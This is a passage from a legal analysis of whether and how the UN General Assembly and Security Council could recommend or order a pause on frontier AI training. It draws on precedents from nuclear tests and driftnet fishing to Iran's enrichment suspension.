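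These rules apply to proposals, not topics, so a delegation cannot use them to obtain a ruling that AI training in general is off limits. Jooste tried to get around this in 1952, when the plenary rule was number 80, by arguing that the General Committee's recommendation to include the apartheid item was itself a proposal. He wanted an early vote because, in his experience, seeking a decision on competence was usually fruitless once a committee had begun an emotional debate.

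A vote cannot give the Assembly a power it lacks, so the defeat of a competence motion shows only that most of those voting believe the Assembly has the power or want the draft to go ahead. Passing the motion does not prove that the Assembly lacks the power, either. A government might support the motion because it dislikes the draft, fears a precedent for its own affairs, or has promised its vote to an ally.

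A motion to adjourn the debate is often more useful to an opponent than a motion on competence. Under rule 74 the proposer may speak, followed by two delegates in favour and two against, and the Assembly then votes at once. The motion also takes precedence over one on competence, so delegates can avoid the legal question. In November 2003 an Assembly committee considering rival proposals for a treaty against human cloning voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to adjourn the debate for two years, though the full Assembly later shortened the delay to one. A draft on an AI pause could be shelved in the same way, without any finding about the Assembly's powers.

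The outcome can also depend on the majority required. Article 18 of the Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for a recommendation on peace and security. Most other decisions need only a simple majority, and abstentions do not count in either case. The Russian draft on AI passed in committee with 58 per cent of the 136 votes cast for or against. If a pause resolution on grounds of peace and security drew 136 such votes in the full Assembly, it would need 91 in favour. Its sponsors would therefore have a reason to present it as an economic or scientific measure, and its opponents would have a reason to insist that it was about security.

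### Myanmar in the Security Council

The Security Council's voting rules distinguish between discussing a subject and acting on it. Any nine of the 15 members can carry a decision on procedure. A decision on substance also needs nine votes, but it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against it. The great powers that sponsored the Charter stated in 1945 that no single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute or situation brought to its attention.

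On 15 September 2006 the United States asked the Council to put the situation in Myanmar on its agenda. The military government there was holding the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, under house arrest, and the army was attacking civilians in ethnic minority areas. Ten members voted in favour. China, Russia, Qatar and the Republic of the Congo voted against, and Tanzania abstained. China and Russia objected that Myanmar was no threat to international peace, but the vote was procedural, so the item went on the agenda.

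Four months later, on 12 January 2007, the Council voted on a draft resolution from the United States and Britain. It called on Myanmar's government to stop attacks on civilians, free all political prisoners and begin a genuine political dialogue. Nine members voted for it, which would have been enough for a procedural decision, but China and Russia vetoed it.

China described Myanmar's problems as mainly the internal affair of a sovereign state. South Africa, by then a democracy and a new member of the Council, also voted against the resolution. It argued that the matter belonged with other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, and that a resolution could harm the Secretary-General's contacts with Myanmar's government. South Africa was objecting to the choice of UN body, and it accepted that the UN could properly consider Myanmar's conduct.

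The Council kept Myanmar on its agenda and continued to discuss it after the vetoes. In October 2007, after the government had crushed large protests, the Council issued a statement, with China and Russia's agreement, deploring the violence. In December 2022 it finally adopted a resolution on Myanmar, with China, Russia and India abstaining. Once a subject is on the agenda, other members can raise it again when events or votes change.

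AI has reached the Council's agenda without such a dispute. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of a meeting on 24 September 2025, records the South Korean president of the Council declaring the agenda adopted without a vote. Guterres repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Yoshua Bengio told members that countries might not trust each other, so any agreement on AI would need technology to verify it. The agenda item was general and contained no accusation against any country. A proposal to discuss training runs in the United States or China would be more like the Myanmar vote of 2006. It might get onto the agenda with nine votes despite the objection of the country concerned, but that country could then veto a resolution.

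### One draft, clause by clause

Suppose that a group of states submits a draft to the General Assembly on training AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is ten times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. One country, State X, has such a training run under way. The invented draft has five clauses, in which the Assembly:

1. *discusses* the risks of training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
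2. *requests* a report from the Secretary-General on whether states could verify a pause;
3. *calls upon* all states to suspend such training on their territory for six months;
4. *calls upon* State X to suspend its present training run at once;
5. *decides* that all states shall prohibit such training until the Assembly permits it again.

Article 10 is enough to let the General Assembly discuss large training runs, because they bear on the economy, on science and possibly on peace, all of which are within the scope of the Charter. State X could argue, as South Africa did, that a debate about its data centres is intervention, but decades of UN practice contradict this. It would do better to oppose the agenda item or move to adjourn the debate, since neither requires it to win a legal argument.

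When a UN General Assembly resolution "requests" a report from the Secretary-General, the clause is binding on him, because Article 98 of the Charter obliges him to perform the tasks that the Assembly gives him. The Assembly may order such studies under Article 13, but the clause imposes no duty on any state. Opponents could object to the cost, or point out that the Assembly already has a scientific panel on AI. They would have a good legal objection if the clause also told UN staff to inspect data centres. In 1962 the International Court of Justice said that the Assembly may set up bodies to investigate or observe, but that their use depends on the consent of the states concerned. Without that consent, the report would have to rely on public information and whatever governments and companies chose to provide.

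**Calls upon all states.** Article 10 also covers this clause, because "calls upon" expresses a recommendation when the Assembly uses it. Sponsors might add Article 14 if they could describe a situation that threatens the general welfare. Opponents could say that suspending training is "action" that only the Council may take, but the Certain Expenses opinion rebuts that argument. Kelsen's reading of Article 2(7) would support a more serious objection for training with no effects abroad, but few governments could raise it without contradicting their votes on apartheid.

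The clause applies to every state, but only a few have a training run of this size to suspend. Those states would probably complain that the Assembly was using a general rule to single them out. The 1952 appeal to all members to respect human rights was similar, since everyone knew which country had prompted it. A general rule is not unlawful just because it affects only a few states. The complaint is political, though it may influence those states' allies.

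**Calls upon State X.** This clause is still only a recommendation. Article 11(2) lets the Assembly make recommendations to "the state or states concerned" if a member has brought the question to it as one of peace and security, and Article 14 covers "any situation". The objection from domestic jurisdiction is stronger here because the sponsors have to explain why this training run concerns other countries. That would be easy if AI agents from the same developer had recently broken into foreign hospitals' systems, and much harder if the run were isolated and the developer had a clean record.

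State X could also invoke Article 12 if the Security Council were already dealing with the same training run. State X's allies would have reason to keep the question active in the Council, even if they intended to veto any resolution.

No article in Chapter IV gives the Assembly the power to adopt a clause on AI training that "decides that states shall" do something. Assembly resolutions often use the word "decides", for instance to convene a conference, appoint a panel or approve the UN budget. The International Court of Justice accepted that some of these decisions have direct legal effect, and Article 17 requires members to pay the share of the budget that the Assembly assigns to them. But that duty comes from the Charter, not from the word "decides", and the Charter has no similar provision on training. The clause also fails under Article 2(7), even on Lauterpacht's narrow reading, because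 it is an order. The presumption from 1962 does not make it valid, because a proper purpose does not let the Assembly command what it may only recommend.

The fifth clause would also put the others at risk, because a competence motion under rule 79 is directed at the proposal, and one indefensible clause could lead members to reject the whole draft. Under rule 89, any delegate may ask for a separate vote on part of a proposal, so the Assembly could delete the fifth clause and keep the rest. The sponsors would do better to replace it before the vote. The new clause could call the Security Council's attention to a situation likely to endanger peace, as Article 11(3) allows. If the sponsors want enforcement, Article 11(2) requires the Assembly to refer the question to the Council.

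## Recommending a pause to states

The invented draft contained two lawful requests for a pause, one to all states and one to State X alone. Both would leave State X free to continue its training run, so whether they are worth adopting depends on what else a recommendation does. The General Assembly's past requests provide enough evidence to judge this. It has asked states to stop nuclear tests, seabed mining, a type of fishing, human cloning and executions, with very uneven results.

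### The legal effect of a recommendation

Because a recommendation creates no duty to comply, State X would not breach the Charter by continuing to train, and no other state could claim compensation from it on that ground. The recommendation would also give State X's government no new power over its companies. If its ministers wanted to comply but had no legal authority to halt a private training run, they would need new legislation or the developer's agreement.

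Lawyers disagree about whether a state must consider a recommendation. The dispute dates from a 1955 International Court of Justice case on voting procedure. South Africa then administered South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate, and the UN General Assembly supervised it. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in a separate opinion that a state in South Africa's position must consider the Assembly's recommendations in good faith and give its reasons if it rejects them. He considered this a legal obligation, though a "rudimentary, elastic and imperfect" one. In his view, a state could lawfully decline a single recommendation, but if it persistently ignored a series of them, other members might conclude that it had become disloyal to the Charter. Judge Helge Klaestad agreed that South Africa should consider recommendations in good faith but doubted that this was a true legal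 obligation.

Lauterpacht's argument for a duty to consider recommendations does not transfer easily to AI. South Africa held South West Africa on terms set by an international organization and had to report to it on how it governed, whereas no state holds its data centres on such terms. Supporters of a wider duty can cite Article 56 of the UN Charter, in which members pledge to cooperate with the UN on economic, social, health and human rights matters. That pledge may well rule out ignoring a recommendation altogether. But a government can fulfil a duty to consider a recommendation by refusing it and giving reasons, so the duty is mainly useful because it gives other governments grounds to demand those reasons.

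A recommendation can also be evidence of customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons for the General Assembly, the Court said that resolutions may help to show that states regard a practice as legally required, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. It held that a long series of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish a rule, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

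A resolution requesting a six-month training pause would be even weaker evidence of a customary rule, since states that ask each other to stop usually accept that they are free to continue. To help build such a rule, the Assembly would at least have to call the pause a legal duty.

### France and the Sahara tests

The closest precedent for a request to State X dates from 1959. France was preparing its first nuclear explosion at Reggane in Algeria, which it then ruled, and Morocco brought the matter to the Assembly. In resolution 1379 (XIV) of 20 November, the Assembly expressed grave concern at France's plan to conduct nuclear tests and asked it "to refrain from such tests". The vote was 51 to 16, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly was asking one named government to give up a technology programme on territory that government regarded as its own, before the programme had harmed anybody.

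France's delegate, Jules Moch, replied that the site was remote and that the other nuclear powers had already exploded about 200 devices. He said France would renounce the weapon if they renounced theirs. The United States and Britain voted with France. France exploded its bomb on 13 February 1960, and by 1966 it had carried out 17 tests in Algeria, the later ones underground.

The resolution is good evidence that the Assembly may address such a request to one state, but it gives little reason to expect the state to comply. Moch's complaint about unequal treatment would also come up again in any debate on AI. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing a voluntary halt to testing, but they already had nuclear weapons. A country asked to pause while others kept more capable models could object on the same grounds. The leading country would instead object that a non-binding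 pause would let its rivals catch up.

### The seabed mining moratorium

In the 1960s companies began planning to mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor, beyond any state's jurisdiction. Developing countries feared that the few states with the technology would take the best sites before an international system was set up to share the proceeds. On 15 December 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2574 D (XXIV) by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. It declared that, until such a system existed, states and persons "are bound to refrain" from exploiting the area's resources, and that no claim to any part of the area would be recognized.

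The resolution used the legal phrase "are bound", but the Assembly had no power to impose the duty. The United States and the Soviet Union voted against it. Opponents argued that seabed mining was a freedom of the high seas, which the Assembly could not suspend, and that a moratorium would discourage companies from developing the technology. In January 1970 the State Department told Congress that the resolution did not bind the United States, though the government had to consider it in good faith. This is close to Lauterpacht's position. The American companies continued exploring.

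In 1980 Congress passed a law that licensed exploration and allowed commercial mining from 1988. Meanwhile, states negotiated a system for the seabed as part of the law of the sea treaty. No company had begun commercial mining by 1988, mainly because the nodules cost too much to raise and metal prices were low. Anyone who looked only at the absence of mining might wrongly credit the moratorium. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI if developers delayed a large training run for lack of chips or money shortly after the Assembly had asked for a pause.

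### The driftnet moratoria

A large-scale driftnet is a curtain of fine netting, often tens of kilometres long, that hangs in the open sea and entangles whatever swims into it. In the late 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used these nets to catch squid, tuna and salmon, but the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds, sharks and turtles.

In 1989 the United States and Japan submitted rival drafts to the Assembly, and the delegations merged them. In resolution 44/225, adopted without a vote on 22 December, the Assembly recommended moratoria on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992, and an earlier end to such fishing in the South Pacific. Japan had argued that the science did not justify a ban, so the resolution allowed a moratorium to be avoided or lifted in a region if the countries concerned jointly produced a statistically sound analysis and took effective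 conservation measures based on it.

The exception put the burden of proof on the fishing states. Observers sailed with the fleets in 1990, and scientists met in British Columbia in June 1991 to review the observers' records. Governments did not agree that the nets were harmless. In resolution 46/215 of 20 December 1991, again adopted without a vote, the Assembly called for driftnet fishing to be halved by mid-1992 and for a complete global moratorium, with no end date, to be in place by the end of that year.

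The Asian fleets largely stopped on time. Some illegal fishing continued in the North Pacific, and Italian boats kept using long driftnets in the Mediterranean for years. Still, an industry of several hundred vessels closed within about three years of the first recommendation.

### The declaration on human cloning

Of the precedents, the cloning declaration comes closest to limiting research. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos to obtain stem cells. Neither side gave way, and after the 2003 adjournment the delegations settled for a declaration instead of a treaty.

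The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning as resolution 59/280 on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on member states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of cloning could read this as a complete ban, while supporters of stem cell research could read it as covering only the forms that offend dignity. Britain voted against the declaration, said that it would not change the British approach to research, and continued to license therapeutic cloning. China also voted against it and continued to allow therapeutic cloning.

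The United States voted in favour in 2005, and so accepted that the Assembly may call on every state to prohibit a line of scientific work, including laboratory work that produces nothing for sale. A future American delegate could still argue that a training pause is unwise, but would have difficulty arguing that the Assembly may not make recommendations about research.

### The death penalty and the sovereignty amendment

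The longest series of requests for a moratorium concerns the death penalty, and it is the best guide to how opponents would fight a moratorium on AI. In 1994, Singapore won an amendment to an Italian draft that affirmed each state's sovereign right to choose its penalties. Many supporters of the original draft then refused to vote for the amended one, and it failed in committee by 36 votes to 44, with 74 abstentions.

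The sponsors tried again in 2007, and the Assembly adopted resolution 62/149 by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions. The resolution called on states that kept the death penalty to establish a moratorium on executions "with a view to abolishing the death penalty". Fifty-eight states then recorded their objection in a letter to the Secretary-General, partly to stop the resolution from counting as evidence of customary law that would bind them.

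Support grew as the Assembly repeated its call. It adopted its tenth such resolution on 17 December 2024 by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions, according to Amnesty International's *UN member states move closer to rejecting death penalty as lawful punishment* (2024). The latest vote, on 13 November 2026, was 133 to 33, with 16 abstentions. Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026) presents this as the Assembly's adoption of the text, but The Tribune's *Travesty to term" capital punishment "state-inflicted death* places the vote in the Third Committee, which deals with social and human rights questions, so the plenary still had to take the final vote.

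India said in that debate that there was no international consensus against capital punishment and that every state may determine its own penalties. The American representative, Yaryna Ferencevych, argued that the decision belongs to each country's democratic process, that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits the death penalty within limits, and that the text did not advance the UN's core mandate of peace and security. The first and last of these arguments could be used almost unchanged against an AI pause.

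Singapore has also repeatedly reintroduced its amendment, which reaffirms "the sovereign right of all countries to develop their own legal systems" in accordance with their obligations under international law. The amendment passed in committee by 96 votes to 73 in 2018 (UN, *Daily Noon Briefing*), 103 to 68 in 2022 (UN, *Missing Persons, Extrajudicial Executions, Death Penalty Moratorium among Rights Questions*), and 105 to 65 in 2024 (UN, *Texts on Trafficking in Women and Girls, Death Penalty Moratorium*). The United States backed it again in 2026, and the approved text contains the reaffirmation.

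Singapore calls the amendment neutral. Its opponents say governments will use it as an excuse to disregard the moratorium, and Amnesty International wants it removed. The amendment changes almost nothing in law, because a recommendation never took away any state's right to set penalties, and the added paragraph leaves states' international obligations intact. But it has given its supporters a way to back the moratorium. In 2024 only 36 states voted against the moratorium in committee, while 105 had voted for the amendment, so more than 40 states must have supported both.

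Sponsors of an AI pause should expect a similar paragraph affirming every state's sovereign right to develop AI. They would do better to accept it than to repeat the 1994 walkout.

The effect on executions is harder to establish. Amnesty International says that the resolutions carry considerable moral and political weight, and points to Kenya, Morocco, Zambia, and Antigua and Barbuda, which voted in favour for the first time in 2024. But Zambia had already abolished the death penalty in 2022, and Kenya and Morocco had already gone decades without an execution. The states that execute the most people have mostly voted against, and the 2026 text expresses concern about a surge in reported executions in 2025.

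### Why the driftnet fleets stopped

| Request | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Position of the states with most to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear tests, 1959 | 51–16–15 | France voted against | France tested three months later |
| Seabed mining, 1969 | 62–28–28 | The main industrial states voted against | Exploration continued; no commercial mining, mostly for reasons of cost |
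| Driftnets, 1989 and 1991 | No vote | Japan and other fishing states joined the consensus; Taiwan was not a UN member | The large fleets stopped, with some illegal fishing |
| Human cloning, 2005 | 84–34–37 | Britain and China voted against | Both still allowed therapeutic cloning |
| Death penalty, 2007 | 104–54–29 | Most states that regularly executed people voted against | Executions continued in those states |

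The driftnet moratorium is the only one of the five that the states concerned accepted, and they had strong reasons to do so. American law allowed the president to restrict fish imports from countries that undermined conservation agreements. In August 1991 Washington took the first formal step under that law against South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, which sold the United States many goods besides fish, announced in November that it would end driftnet fishing. A year later Congress passed another law, which provided for port closures and import bans against countries whose vessels kept using the nets.

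The Assembly's resolutions helped secure compliance, although American pressure may have mattered more, since Taiwan complied without having a seat in the UN. The resolutions set a common deadline, and Congress cited them when it passed the 1992 law. They also gave the United States some protection from the charge that it was imposing its own fishing standards on others. It was open to that charge because a trade panel had ruled in 1991 against an American embargo on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins.

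The fishery was also easy to give up. It was worth little to the Japanese economy, governments could compensate the crews, and squid boats could switch to other gear. Aircraft and patrol ships could spot violations.

A small number of states could stop nearly all AI training, as was true of driftnet fishing, but a pause would be harder to secure in other respects. Governments treat frontier AI as a source of economic and military power, and outsiders would find a training run far harder to identify than a net. Most importantly, the United States, which applied the pressure over driftnets in 1991, would itself have to be pressured to pause AI training. The EU's market is large enough to matter to American developers, and the EU could in principle make access to it depend on compliance with a recommended pause. It would need a legal basis in its own treaties and would have to defend the measure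 under trade law. The Assembly's vote would help more with the trade-law defence than with the legal basis.

### Resolution 78/265 and the word "use"

At the request of the United States, the UN General Assembly has already asked states to stop using some AI systems. It adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is mostly about development aid, access to technology and national regulation. But paragraph 5 calls on all member states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that nobody can run without breaching international human rights law, or that create undue risks for people's human rights.

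Like the moratorium clause in the Council of Europe's convention, this request covers the use of AI systems but not their training. An employer that switched off an unlawful system for ranking job applicants would comply with paragraph 5, even if the supplier then began training a larger version.

The drafters distinguished development from use. The preamble divides an AI system's life cycle into eleven stages, with "development", "testing" and "use" listed separately, and paragraph 5 applies its request to stop only to use. Elsewhere the text promotes the development of safe AI systems, encourages risk assessment during design and development, and favours common standards for training and testing. It also states that safety standards should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation, which makes it harder to derive a pause from the text.

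Someone arguing for a pause would start with the opening words of paragraph 5, which require respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Development is part of the life cycle, so a training run that depended on stolen medical records would conflict with that requirement. This argument could support stopping a particular run because of how the developer conducted it, but not pausing every run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, since most of them might violate nobody's rights.

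An agent that acts on live websites during training already affects outsiders, so a lawyer could argue that this training counts as use. The eleven-stage list makes that argument difficult, and even if it succeeded, it would lead at most to a request to train the agent in isolation.

American sponsorship of the resolution is most useful as evidence about the General Assembly's competence. The United States drafted the text, gathered more than 120 co-sponsors and welcomed its adoption. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in an American law journal, quotes the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, as saying that all 193 members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". The United States would not have asked the Assembly to adopt such a text if it thought AI lay outside the Assembly's powers.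 Nor would it have accepted a call for states to stop using certain systems if it regarded every such request as intervention in domestic affairs. It later supported a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries with AI, adopted in July 2024.

These positions weaken the American claim of February 2026 that the UN overreached by appointing a scientific panel, but they do not bar Washington from making it. Although the Biden administration sponsored the 2024 resolution, it was never binding, and a later government may change US policy on it. That government cannot easily argue that the Charter has always excluded AI, because every UN member, including the United States, acted on the opposite view.

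The concession falls well short of a pause. According to the law journal note, resolution 78/265 doesn't create rules, start treaty negotiations or propose an international form of AI governance. The resolution names no country, lets each state judge which systems pose undue risks, and repeatedly refers to national priorities and national regulation. It also excludes military AI. An American delegate could therefore defend the 2024 resolution and oppose a training pause without contradiction.

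### Votes on nuclear command and autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in separate texts. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers the whole life cycle of military AI, including development. But in it the Assembly only encouraged states to assess the implications and exchange views, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The Assembly has gone further on two narrower subjects.

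The first is nuclear command. The December 2025 resolution on human control uses the verb "demands", as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). "Demands" is stronger than "calls upon", but the resolution is still a recommendation because the Assembly's power does not depend on the verb it chooses. The nine opponents in the plenary were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations.

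Four of the Security Council's five permanent members thus rejected the demand. Three of them, the United States, Britain and France, had voluntarily promised much the same thing in 2022. Governments may accept a limit as their own policy and still refuse to let the Assembly prescribe it, especially for their most sensitive weapons. The request also concerned how states may use AI in one system, and did not restrict which models they could train.

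The second subject is autonomous weapons, where press accounts of the 2026 vote are easy to misread. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted in the General Assembly on 29 October for a resolution urging negotiations on rules for such weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) also describes it as an Assembly vote.

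The date points to the First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts in late October and early November. The committee approved another disarmament text that autumn, which was due before the plenary in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). The previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons followed the same calendar. The committee voted on 6 November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the plenary voted on 1 December, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records the plenary vote of 2 December 2024. The committee figures for nuclear command come from the Arms Control Association.

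| Text | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Not given here | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 (probable stage) | Due in December |

Vote totals usually rise between the committee and the plenary because more delegations attend the plenary. Sponsors who cite the committee vote as the Assembly's decision are making an error that others can easily correct.

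The Assembly asked states to negotiate on autonomous weapons, not to stop building them. They had an opportunity within three weeks, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva from 16 November. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection from among the five states that had lost the vote in New York could block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

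## Ordering a pause through the Security Council

A government that disregards the General Assembly's request for a training pause faces at most political consequences. To put State X under a legal duty to stop, sponsors would have to take their draft to the Security Council. In Article 24 of the Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions.

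### From a finding to an order

Most binding orders rest on Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council normally begins by finding, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to civil wars, coups, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Council can then call on the parties under Article 40 to accept provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without prejudging anybody's rights. Article 41 covers stronger measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. A six-month halt to State X's training run would fit Article 40 well, since X could resume afterwards and would not have admitted doing anything unlawful. If X refused, the Council could use Article 41 to forbid other states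 to sell it AI chips. X could not avoid those sanctions by calling training a domestic matter, because Article 2(7)'s bar on UN intervention in domestic matters does not apply to enforcement measures.

An order needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on orders under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto an order to halt training by its own developers. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days. It can criticize the veto and recommend a pause itself.

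### When the wording binds

Only some sentences in a Council resolution are orders, and the usual test for identifying them comes from the Court's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In resolution 276 (1970) the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with its government that were inconsistent with that finding. The resolution did not mention Chapter VII. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for other states.

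Some governments argued that only enforcement measures under Chapter VII are binding. The Court disagreed because Article 25 stands outside that chapter and refers to the Council's decisions in general. Other articles already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures, so Article 25 would add nothing if it covered only those. To find out whether the Council has used its power to bind, a reader should consider:

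- the terms of the resolution;
- the discussions that led to it;
- the Charter provisions it invokes;
- any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences.

The Court applied this test and found the relevant parts of resolution 276 binding, including the paragraph that began "calls upon". The same words in a General Assembly resolution on AI training would only be a recommendation. Britain and France rejected the Court's wider reading of Article 25, and many governments still treat a reference to Chapter VII as the sign that a resolution is binding. Drafters of a mandatory pause would therefore be wise to cite Chapter VII, include an Article 39 finding and use the verb "decides" or "demands". If the resolution only "urges" a state to consider a pause, the state can decline.

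### Limits on the Council's discretion

In his dissent from the Namibia opinion, the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice warned that states can easily present any sharp controversy as a latent threat to peace. If such a threat were enough for the Security Council to act, he thought, the Council could use peace as a pretext for almost anything. The objection applies with some force to AI because AI could cause nearly every kind of harm.

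The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the Council's limits more fully in 1995. The Council had created the tribunal two years earlier. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. The chamber rejected the idea that the Council stands above the law. It described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept than a legal one, but said the Council must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles when it finds that such a threat exists.

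The judges rejected Tadić's challenge because there was plainly an armed conflict and the Council has wide discretion in choosing its measures. They read the list in Article 41 as examples, so it did not matter that the list omits criminal courts. By the same reasoning, it would not matter that it omits limits on computing. The judges also described Article 40 measures as a "holding operation" that produces a standstill, which is close to an ordinary definition of a pause.

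State X would have few places to make Tadić's argument. Tadić could raise it as a defendant, but no court has a regular power to review Council resolutions at a state's request. In 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under an aviation treaty against American and British demands that it surrender two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Before the Court ruled, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court declined to intervene because, under Article 103 of the Charter, Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to override the treaty.

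### Iran's enrichment suspension

The closest precedent for a mandatory training pause concerns Iran's uranium enrichment, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors from the IAEA found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. In September 2003 the agency's Board of Governors called on Iran to suspend enrichment, and a month later Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would.

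Iran's promise was voluntary. When the Board declared in September 2004 that a full suspension was necessary to build confidence, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, replied that no international body could oblige Iran to suspend. In November Iran agreed with the three European governments on a wider suspension while they negotiated. The Board welcomed it as "a voluntary, non-legally-binding, confidence building measure".

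Iran had a good legal argument that it owed the IAEA only full reports and inspections. The agency's statute lets its Board call on a state to remedy violations of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check that the state is not diverting nuclear material. Iran had violated its agreement by failing to report material and activities, but the agreement did not prohibit enrichment itself, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

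The talks failed. Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005, and broke the agency's seals at Natanz the following January. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have the matter reported to the Security Council, and again said that a suspension was necessary. The Council first issued a statement asking Iran to comply. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors.

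On 31 July the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. It acted under Article 40 "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". It demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, "including research and development", and threatened Article 41 sanctions if Iran did not comply by 31 August.

The Board had only deemed the suspension necessary, so the word "required" overstates what it did. The Council created the legal duty. From then on Iran could not end the suspension by withdrawing its consent, and under Article 103 the duty took precedence over any right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The order also covered research, which matters for AI because it rebuts any claim that the Council may regulate only finished weapons.

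In the resolution, the Council expressed concern about "proliferation risks" but did not state that there was a threat to the peace under Article 39. Most lawyers infer that finding from the resolution's reference to Chapter VII. Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, told the Council that a peaceful programme threatened nobody and that the resolution therefore had no legal basis.

Iran kept enriching uranium, and in December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which repeated the order under Article 41 and banned sales of certain nuclear and missile goods to Iran. The Council imposed three more rounds of sanctions by 2010. Iran had run a cascade of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. It had also begun enriching to nearly 20 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

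Iran accepted limits only through negotiations, in an interim deal in 2013 and a full agreement in 2015. The full agreement capped Iran's enrichment without stopping it. The Council endorsed it in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier orders once Iran had carried out its initial commitments. Supporters of sanctions say economic pressure made Iran negotiate. Critics say Iran compromised when the other side stopped insisting on zero enrichment. Both may be right. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was not honouring the agreement. This brought the old resolutions, including 1696, back into force at the end of September, though Iran, Russia and China called this invalid.

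Iran thus observed only the voluntary suspension. An order to halt AI training would face the same difficulty, and the Council would have fewer advantages than it had in 2006. It then had an agency that could count centrifuges, a formal finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and a target without a veto. For AI, there is no international inspectorate, no treaty sets reporting duties that a developer's government could violate, and the two leading countries are permanent members with vetoes.

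### The demands on India and Pakistan

The Council had responded more mildly after India and then Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in May 1998. On 6 June it unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, demanding that both refrain from further tests. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles to carry them, and to stop producing material for bombs.

This request covered whole weapons programmes, so its subject matter was even broader than that of the request to Iran. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII or threaten sanctions. Under the Namibia test, the word "demands" is some evidence that the Council meant the ban on tests to bind, while the rest of the resolution looks more like a recommendation. India and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had broken no promise under it. India called the resolution coercive and unhelpful.

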